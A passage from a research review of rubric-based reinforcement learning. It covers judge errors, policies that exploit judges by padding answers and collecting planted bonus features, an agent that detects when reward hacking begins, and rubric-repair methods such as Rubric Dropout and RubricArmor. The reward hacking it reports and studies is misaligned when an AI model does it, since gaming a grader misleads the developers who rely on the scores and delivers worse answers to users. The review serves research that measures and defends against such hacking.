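| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate may have risen partly because real improvements were running out. If the judge keeps making the same number of mistakes while correct new credits become rarer, the rate goes up. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also got worse late in training. The panel's rubric score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's marks kept rising.

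HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, gave a similar result. The policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper describes this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its figures give 19%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 31.6% at step 450.

Larger policies had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical training with GPT-4o-mini on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

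### Three common judging errors

To find out what the policies were exploiting, the researchers examined all 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. They used GPT-5.4 to describe why each error happened, based on the judge's and the panel's explanations. The errors fall into three groups of similar size.

| Error | Share | How it could happen with the Lisbon rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The plan avoids stairs but climbs a steep hill |
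| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The plan crosses a park, and the judge assumes there is a rest stop |
| Matching the criterion too loosely | 29.4% | The plan mentions the city's hills, and the judge accepts that as avoiding them |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of marking rubrics and not from weaknesses specific to one model. This is plausible, but language models also described and sorted the errors, and may have used similar terms whichever judge made them.

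About a third of the errors involved a criterion with two requirements, only one of which the response met. Splitting such criteria should prevent many of these mistakes. For example, "Avoids steep hills and stairs" could become two items.

### Knowing when to stop

A panel of three expensive models is impractical for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning signal that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it comes from the policy's own probabilities:

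1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each test request.
2. They calculate the average log probability per token that the policy assigns to those responses when it can see the rubric.
3. They calculate the same average for the same responses when the policy sees only the request.

gap = average log probability without the rubric − average log probability with it

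Suppose the average is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, so the gap is −0.4. If the average without the rubric later rises to −1.2 and the average with it stays at −1.0, the gap narrows to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, from the request alone, the responses it would write if it could see the rubric.

The gap correlated strongly with the panel's rubric scores (0.91 to 0.97 in the four runs) and was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. The training judge's score did not indicate when the panel's score had peaked, because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

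However, stopping at the right moment gained only a little. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, relying on the training judge's score meant stopping at the end, when the panel's score was 0.45 to 1.81 points out of 100 below its best. Stopping when the gap was narrowest left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its best.

The signal also misses whatever the rubric leaves out, because it only measures how closely the policy behaves like a model that has read the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, as if the policy were still improving, but other ratings of its responses suggested that it had become worse.

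### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the model before training, on 500 prompts. When the panel's models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. They also rated both models' responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

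| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The reversal probably happened because the policy improved on what the rubric covered and got worse on what it didn't. A weak judge can't explain it, because the same strong models gave both sets of verdicts.

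The size of the reversal depends partly on the instructions for judging without the rubric, and different instructions might have produced a smaller margin in favour of the untrained model. The judging models were instructed to assess the five qualities in the table and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims, so a longer answer could lose marks even if no larger share of its claims were false.

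The overall rating still fell less with a better training judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and by 0.95 when GPT-OSS-120B was, apparently with GPT-5.4 as the only rater. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The same conflict appeared on HealthBench, which provides much of the evidence that rubric training improves medical answers. Training with GPT-OSS-120B raised the policy's HealthBench score from 21% to 31%, but a panel of strong judges rated its answers slightly lower overall when judging without the rubric (4.41, down from 4.64). On the 718 prompts where most of the panel had a clear preference both with and without the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model 68% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model 57% of the time without it.

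### Why the answers grew longer

One rubric from RubricHub's medical data, reproduced in *Rubric Dropout*, shows how a policy can learn to write too much. The request is only for the typical age range of children who get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. One sentence would answer it, but the rubric has 16 criteria. They require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a separate section on the upper age limit and at least two uses of each of two synonymous medical terms. Only two require a brief answer that keeps to the age range.

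Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise faults, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but can't foresee every way an answer might be wrong, vague or bloated.

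Under such a rubric, adding a paragraph often earns credit and rarely loses any. During training with GPT-OSS-120B, the average medical response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose. By weight, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a model can meet these criteria by adding a stock sentence.

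To see whether these changes were related, the researchers compared responses to the same request at different stages of training. Responses that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more false ones (0.20). But the number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). This suggests that the longer answers contained more errors because they made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. The additional errors still matter, because a patient may act on one of them.

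The explanation is reasonable, but the correlations don't prove it. The researchers did not test it directly by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They trained each configuration only once, and all their ratings came from models. RubricHub may also be an extreme case, since its procedure is designed to add demanding criteria to drafts.

Other experiments offer mixed evidence. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing Pitfall items made no difference to HealthBench scores, but HealthBench mostly rewards responses for what they include, so it may not capture the benefit of penalising faults. Human experts saw a milder version of the same trade-off in Goel and colleagues' experiment, where the model's research plans met more requirements after training but were less clear and less feasible.

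### Planting a bias on purpose

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

A second judge gives a bonus of 1 if a response contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers tested four features: particular words, a friendly closing phrase, praise for the response itself and a rigid three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct, for eight runs.

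In six of the runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. In the other two, which rewarded a friendly closing on VerInstruct and a three-part format on HealthBench, it never learned to exploit the bonus. The researchers suspect that these features appeared too rarely in its responses for it to do so in the time available.

They dated the start of hacking to the first step where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

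| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Policies generally found the bonus sooner when the feature already appeared in good responses, possibly because ordinary training makes such features more common as it improves quality. Six runs are too few to establish this, but they show that hacking can start late. A 400-step trial with either self-praise bonus would have ended before hacking appeared.

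Wang and colleagues also tested how the hacking affected benchmark scores. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, while training with the bonus for the particular words or the friendly closing left it slightly above the untrained model's. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three policies that hacked the reward on VerInstruct scored below the untrained model.

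A benchmark graded by a judge can miss this kind of damage. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored much lower on IFBench than the policy trained without a bonus (23.7 against 33.3), but it scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5). The researchers suggest that its new habits may have appealed to Arena-Hard's judge.

A natural bias is probably weaker and less consistent than a fixed bonus, so the experiment doesn't show how often hacking happens with ordinary judges. The main experiments also used only one small policy.

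Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find when hacking began. It reads the requests, responses, rubrics and total rewards in the training log, but can't see which part of the reward came from the bonus. The agent compares early and late responses, proposes what changed, measures the change with code and searches for when it started. Using Qwen3.5-plus, it dated the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five of the six runs, and cost about five cents per run. In the other run, the three-part format spread gradually, and the agent's date was 82 steps late. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time gave no alert in three of the six runs.

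Hacking occurred in all six of these runs, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also sometimes correctly identified when the hacking occurred but misidentified its cause. In the run that rewarded friendly closings, for example, it reported that the model was padding its responses with commentary about them. A developer who acted on that report might not fix the real problem.

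### Adding criteria against padding

Using a stronger judge reduces undeserved credit but doesn't fill gaps in the rubric, so some developers add the same criterion to every rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues, for example, used a universal requirement to discourage overviews, following earlier work that added three fixed instructions to a reward model to address a similar problem.

He et al. added criteria designed to prevent reward hacking. When they removed these criteria from the training data, Llama 4 Maverick again produced overlong responses and text that misled the judge. With the criteria, its responses were more coherent and relevant. They compared the responses by reading them and reported no scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

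A general criterion has to be easy to grade and carry enough weight. The universal requirement covers both directness and tone, so a judge might pass a rambling answer because its tone is right. This would be an example of the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found, which is passing a response that meets only one of a criterion's two requirements. The nursemaid's elbow rubric already had two criteria that favour a short answer, but the other 14 mostly rewarded adding content.

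### Changing the criteria at every step

At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest, which keep their original wording. It uses the same remaining criteria for every response in a GRPO group, so the rewards remain comparable. The judge still marks the full list, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

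Randomly removing criteria is meant to make shortcuts less reliable. Suppose two Lisbon plans each score four points above their group's average. The first gets its whole lead from a single four-point criterion, while the second leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both plans lead by two points on average, but the first plan's lead is always either zero or four (a standard deviation of 2), while the second's varies less (a standard deviation of 1). The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements than from exploiting one criterion. The paper offers this as an intuition and doesn't claim to prove that it explains the results.

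The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then tested the models on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger grader. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses rose to 72%. The table shows the average scores Claude gave between steps 400 and 600.

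| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the average, but the medical gains may be noise. A second run of the 4B medical model with 50% dropout scored 23.1, slightly below the score without dropout. That is 3.1 points lower than the first run, a difference larger than any medical gain in the table. Some of the science gains are much larger, but most of those settings had only one run.

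Dropout also slows the decline without preventing it. Without dropout, the largest science model peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. With 50% dropout, it peaked at 69.8%, also near step 200, and fell to about 53% by step 600. A developer who stopped the run without dropout at its peak would have a much better model than one who used dropout and trained to step 600. But finding the peak requires a trustworthy outside measure, so dropout may be most useful to a developer who doesn't have one.

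Some of the late decline may come from answers being cut off at the length limit. Late in the science run without dropout, every response reached that limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. A length penalty might have prevented some of this.

Random removal works less well when several criteria reward nearly the same thing, as in the nursemaid's elbow rubric. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, which raises that chance to 50%. In the researchers' reported comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain, for the 4B medical model, shrinks to about 0.9 when both runs of each method are included.

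The researchers also tried a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's responses differ most. It scored 27.0 on the largest medical model, compared with 28.2 without it. They suggest that the method may give extra weight to the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. But they tested a modified version of the method in a single run, and the difference is small enough to be noise.

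Dropout changes which criteria count, but it can't add a requirement that the rubric's writer left out. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, and a developer could combine this repair with dropout.

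## What makes generated rubrics more faithful to the request?

Neither a stronger judge nor Rubric Dropout can fill gaps in a rubric, so several groups have tried to repair the criteria before or during training. Most of them test the repaired rubric by its pairwise preference accuracy, which is how often it favours the response that people preferred. If those people are annotators rather than the requester, accuracy can improve without the rubric getting closer to what the requester wanted.

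### Writing bad responses that pass

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use a language model to attack a rubric and repair it before training begins. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. One round of their method, RubricArmor, would go like this:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault. In this case, the answer names Paris but places it in Asia.
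2. A judge marks the answer against the rubric and gives it full marks.
3. A quality judge sees the question, the answer and the alleged fault, but not the rubric. It decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repairer makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault, such as adding a criterion about where Paris is.
5. The first judge marks the same answer again. A reviewer checks that the answer now fails for the right reason and that the change doesn't rule out valid answers.

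The next attack targets the repaired rubric. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row with no accepted change. On one benchmark, the average rubric grows only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most repairs probably sharpen existing criteria.

RubricArmor could fix one fault in the four-item Lisbon rubric, which has no criterion for the request's half-day requirement. The attacker could submit the ten-minute loop with a bench and a café, and the repairer would then add the missing criterion, making the rubric more faithful to the request.

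The method helps less with requirements that the request doesn't state. The quality judge has no information beyond the text of the request, so it would probably count any hilly route as a serious fault, even if this grandmother loves hills. RubricArmor also looks only for bad responses that pass, not for good responses that fail. An attack must earn full marks to succeed, so the attacker's plan will name a café. The repairer is instructed to leave unaffected criteria alone, so the café requirement would probably survive all seven rounds.

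### Where the accuracy gain comes from

Yang and colleagues compared their rubrics with those from direct prompting and several other methods. The criteria in *Chasing the Tail* distinguish between excellent responses. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) split broad criteria into finer ones. Rubric-ARM, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), trains a rubric writer and a judge in turn with reinforcement learning.

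GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses for every method. The table shows pairwise preference accuracy on five of the nine test sets and the average across all nine.

| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 62.0 | 53.7 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 89.9 | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 58.3 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 78.3 | 74.1 | 68.5 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 72.6 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 69.7 | 80.9 | 72.1 |
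| *Chasing the Tail* | 72.4 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 | 74.0 |
| RubricArmor | 74.0 | 67.1 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 91.6 | 77.1 |

RubricArmor raised the average by 7 points over direct prompting, but about three-quarters of that gain came from four sets on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. In the knowledge and reasoning sets, the preferred response is the objectively correct one, so a rubric does well if it contains the right answer. The repairer must also write criteria that state the facts a judge needs. These gains therefore mostly show that the rubric writer got better at solving the problem.

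Chat-Hard better tests how well a rubric captures the request, because its rejected responses depart subtly from the instruction. The gain there was 4 points. Yang and colleagues also tried five models as rubric writers. With direct prompting, accuracy on JudgeBench, the source of the knowledge and reasoning sets, ranged from 61.5% to 85.4%, but accuracy on Chat-Hard stayed between 72.6% and 75.8%. The models with higher JudgeBench accuracy apparently could answer more of the questions but were not much better at catching departures from the instruction. RubricArmor improved the Chat-Hard score for all five models, by 2 to 6 points.

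The improvement depends on finding real faults. When the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, average accuracy was 71.7%. When it wrote an answer without a deliberate fault, and the answer was not checked for one, average accuracy was 72.8%. Both versions scored lower than direct prompting on Chat-Hard. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed faults can penalise valid responses. In the full method, the same model serves as both attacker and quality judge, so it may confirm its own misreadings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric.

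Models trained with better rubrics also performed slightly better. The researchers used rubrics for 2,000 WildChat requests to train three small models with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 28.9 to 33.6 with RubricArmor, compared with 31.9 with *Chasing the Tail* and 30.2 with direct prompting. On HealthBench-Hard, the scores were 32.2, 30.0 and 29.6, in the same order, up from 28.9 before training. GPT-4.1 graded these tests and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, so some of the gain could come from biases the two models share.

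Rubric-ARM came close to RubricArmor on Chat and Chat-Hard but did much worse than direct prompting on safety, which is nearly the opposite pattern to the methods that make criteria finer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rubric-ARM, because its rubric writer has only 8 billion parameters and was tested without the judge trained alongside it.

### Splitting broad criteria

*Chasing the Tail* and Shen and colleagues' method are both designed to separate responses that a simpler rubric would score the same. If every Lisbon plan includes a rest stop, a finer criterion might be whether the stops are close enough together. But a rubric writer can always find another difference between two good plans, and the requester may not care about it. In the comparison above, both methods raised average accuracy but did worse than direct prompting on Chat-Hard.

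Shen and colleagues' procedure starts with eight sample responses to the request, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model writes initial criteria, then splits any criterion that more than two of the responses meet. Filters remove near-duplicate criteria and those that favour a weaker model's response over a stronger model's. The process stops after the filters reject 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

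The researchers justify the extra criteria with a bound on how often the rubric picks the wrong response. If all the criteria are equally informative and have equal weight, the bound is:

chance of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Here m is the number of criteria, μ is how strongly each one favors the preferred response, σ is the noise in its verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between the criteria's errors. Suppose μ is half of σ. If the errors are independent, going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers the bound from 0.42 to 0.08. If their correlation is 0.3, the bound falls only from 0.73 to 0.69. This is why the method removes duplicates and adjusts the weights so that overlapping criteria don't count several times. But "wrong" means disagreeing with the preference label, so a criterion can lower the bound just by predicting annotators' choices.

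The second test set is especially useful because the requesters themselves labelled its 10,200 pairs, which come from Chatbot Arena. The table shows pairwise preference accuracy when GPT-4o both writes the rubrics and judges the responses.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | Chatbot Arena pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
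| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Shen and colleagues' full method | 73.3 | 73.7 |

On the requesters' own choices, the full method beat judging without a rubric by 6.6 points. The other three rubrics made the judge worse, including two that helped it on JudgeBench. With Llama 3.1-405B as both rubric writer and judge, the full method's gain was 4 points. Among these repairs, this is the best evidence that changing a rubric can bring it closer to what requesters choose. The evidence is limited because the choices were first reactions and the rubric writer had no information about the requester beyond the prompt.

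A simpler explanation for the JudgeBench result is that Gemini's responses may have helped mainly by giving the rubric writer correct answers to copy into the rubric. When all the sample responses came from GPT-4o, the full method's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3%.

The filter that assumes the stronger model's response is better could also remove criteria that requesters care about. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when people want caution, brevity or a refusal. For example, if the stronger model writes a long Lisbon plan and the weaker one happens to stay under 150 words, the filter would discard the word limit. They also warn that repeated splitting can produce criteria based on quirks of the sample responses.

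Training with this method's rubrics also raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a general test with criteria for each request, from 77.9% to 82.8%, compared with 78.6% with *Chasing the Tail*. The paper's headline claim that reward rose by up to 160% is less informative, because each policy's reward apparently came from its own kind of rubric, and stricter criteria leave more room for improvement.

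Two other groups got weaker results. Yang and colleagues found the method less accurate than *Chasing the Tail* on average, although they used equal weights instead of the adjusted ones. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the method from its description, and it scored 57.6% on RubricBench, slightly below the 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself. The judge marked the two responses separately with Shen and colleagues' rubrics but side by side with its own, which may have affected the result.

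### Revising criteria during training

A fixed rubric can become outdated during training, because the policy may come to meet every criterion or develop faults that the rubric's writer never saw. Suppose all four Lisbon plans in a GRPO group meet all four criteria, so each earns a reward of 1.0 and every advantage is 0. Two of the plans now end with a paragraph praising the route. Adding a criterion that penalizes this praise, with a weight of 1.0, lowers their rewards to 0.75. The advantages are then −1 for those two plans and +1 for the other two, so the policy can learn from the group again.

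*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents OnlineRubrics, which adds such criteria automatically. During training, a second model compares the policy's responses with reference responses and turns the differences into new criteria. For example, if the reference plan ends at the last stop and the policy's plan ends with praise, the second model could add the criterion above. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, o3-mini to write the new criteria, and eight comparisons.

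The rubric changes during this training, so rewards from different stages are hard to compare. The researchers tested the policy throughout training on a fixed set that contained none of the new criteria. On both a general and an expert dataset, policies trained with two versions of OnlineRubrics scored higher than those trained with only human-written rubrics or with a judge's overall rating. Adding criteria evidently didn't stop the policy from learning to meet the original ones.

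This test can't show whether requesters would want the new criteria, because the fixed set doesn't include them. A difference from a reference response may be a fault or just a different choice. For example, if the reference plan names a café and the policy's plan doesn't, the second model might add the café as a requirement.

According to Yang and colleagues, *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the policy and the rubric generator together within each training step. The generator can therefore adapt as the policy improves, instead of relying on a fixed model to notice new differences. This makes the generator's goal important. If it were rewarded simply for finding criteria that the policy fails, it could always find more, because a 150-word plan always leaves something out. It could end up requiring bus timetables and opening hours that no requester asked for.

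Yang and colleagues object that methods which write criteria during training can react only to behaviour the policy has already shown, whereas RubricArmor looks for weaknesses in the rubric beforehand. But RubricArmor's attacker has to guess what a policy will do, while criteria written during training address faults the policy actually has. Yang and colleagues describe the approaches as complementary, and a developer could repair a rubric before training and keep revising it as training proceeds.

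Research tasks give another reason to revise a rubric, because its writer can't know in advance what the model's searches will find. If one search shows that a lift on the Lisbon route is closed, a good plan has to avoid that lift, but a rubric written from the request alone wouldn't include that requirement. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train a deep research model, which searches the web and must support every non-trivial claim with evidence it has found.

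### Borrowing criteria from similar requests

Experts often know what a requester needs but didn't mention, and a model can get some of that knowledge from rubrics that experts wrote. *RubricRAG* finds the 20 HealthBench requests most similar to a new one and gives their physician-written rubrics to Qwen3-14B, which writes the new rubric.

The researchers scored physicians' responses to 300 requests with each generated rubric and with the physicians' own rubric. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the model saw only the request and 0.55 when it also saw the borrowed rubrics. The share of physicians' criteria that the generated rubrics missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria that matched none of the physicians' fell from 56% to 42%, but redundant criteria became more common.

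Using rubrics from similar requests as examples may explain only a small part of the higher correlation. The 0.55 result came from a version in which the model wrote the rubric without reasoning first. When the model did reason first, the correlation was 0.50 with examples from similar requests and 0.47 with examples from random ones. A difference of 0.03 on 300 requests could easily be chance.

Some of the improvement may come from learning the rubric format. The physicians' responses averaged just below zero on rubrics written from the request alone, compared with 0.37 on the physicians' rubrics. An example in the paper suggests why. A woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote ten criteria, five of which gave negative points for good behaviour. One took off 4 points if an answer did not downplay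 the urgency. With borrowed rubrics as examples, the model made this mistake in one of 12 criteria.

The borrowed rubrics also made the criteria more relevant to her situation. Like the physicians' rubric, the new one rewarded advice on what to do while waiting for a transfer and on arranging transport with local services. But it also gave 7 points for recommending a birth plan, which is little help to someone already in labour. That criterion may have come from a request by someone earlier in pregnancy. Borrowing works when the earlier requesters had the same needs, which the model has to infer from the wording of the requests. Borrowing also requires a large collection of expert rubrics, which few fields have.

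### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun and colleagues report almost closing the gap between judges' own rubrics and experts' rubrics on RubricBench. Their method, SVR, selects criteria from a shared bank instead of writing a new rubric for each request. They built the bank from about 36,600 response pairs in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people labelled the better response:

1. For each pair, a model proposes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better than the rejected one.
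2. A small neural network learns which criteria suit which requests, based on the words in the request. Each criterion also gets an overall weight.
3. The researchers find pairs that the system still gets wrong or only narrowly right. A model writes another plausible but inferior response for each, then proposes more criteria to separate the good response from the bad ones.

The researchers go through this cycle three times, dropping redundant or little-used criteria, and end with a bank of 1,024. To choose between responses a and b, the system calculates:

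score = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + αₖwₖzₖ

Here α is how relevant a criterion is to the request, w is its overall weight, and z is the judge's comparison of the two responses on that criterion, which is positive if it favours response a. Response a wins if the total is positive. By default, the system uses six criteria per request.

| Rubric, with GPT-OSS-120B as judge | RubricBench accuracy |
|---|---|
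| None | 55.2 |
| Written by the judge | 59.0 |
| Selected by SVR | 82.8 |
| Written by experts | 83.1 |

The gap to the experts' rubrics shrank from 24.1 points to 0.3. With four other judges, SVR remained far ahead of the judge's own rubrics. On safety, SVR was still almost 9 points behind the experts' rubrics.

The SVR and expert rubrics have nearly equal accuracy, but they seem to capture different requirements. They led to different choices on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, and each was right on about half of those. Both were wrong on 42 pairs, compared with the roughly 33 expected if their errors were unrelated. If the rubrics captured the same requirements, the same judge should make many more of the same mistakes with both.

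SVR also needs very few criteria. Its accuracy was still 81.5% with only one per request, but fell to 64.3% when six criteria were given equal weight. A single, heavily weighted criterion therefore seems to decide most pairs. It may be one that penalizes unnecessary additions, which could often be enough to choose correctly because RubricBench deliberately includes pairs whose rejected response is longer or more elaborate. In one published case, SVR correctly chose a short email over a longer one with unrequested topics. A simple test of this explanation would be to count how often the shorter response is the preferred one.

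Results on other benchmarks don't rule out this possibility. SVR averaged 87.2% across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, while the same judge without a rubric averaged 87.0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the judge was already so accurate that rubrics could add little. SVR did raise accuracy on precise instruction following from 67.5% to 81.9%, which is good evidence that some of its criteria help a judge notice what the request says. But accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 fell from 83.3% to 72.4%.

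The training data may also resemble RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed the 4.9% of training pairs that shared long word sequences with the test benchmarks, which should remove most direct copies, but some of the remaining pairs could still come from the same sources as RubricBench. Both datasets have categories called general, code and STEM, though these labels are too common to prove a connection.

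They have not trained a policy with SVR. When the judge scored each response separately, as is usual in GRPO, accuracy fell to 79.7%, which might still be high enough to use the criteria as a reward. But that reward would favour whatever annotators tend to prefer in responses to similar-looking requests. If they usually preferred friendly replies, for example, a criterion for friendliness could get a high weight even for requesters who don't care about it. The Lisbon request would get a criterion about hills only if the bank already contained one.

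Sun and colleagues found that the bank also lacks a criterion for whether a response has done what the requester asked. In one RubricBench pair, the requester wanted help polishing an 800-character self-introduction for graduate school. One response gave four suggestions, and the other gave the full revised text. SVR chose the suggestions because they had a clear structure, but the experts' rubric required the revised text.
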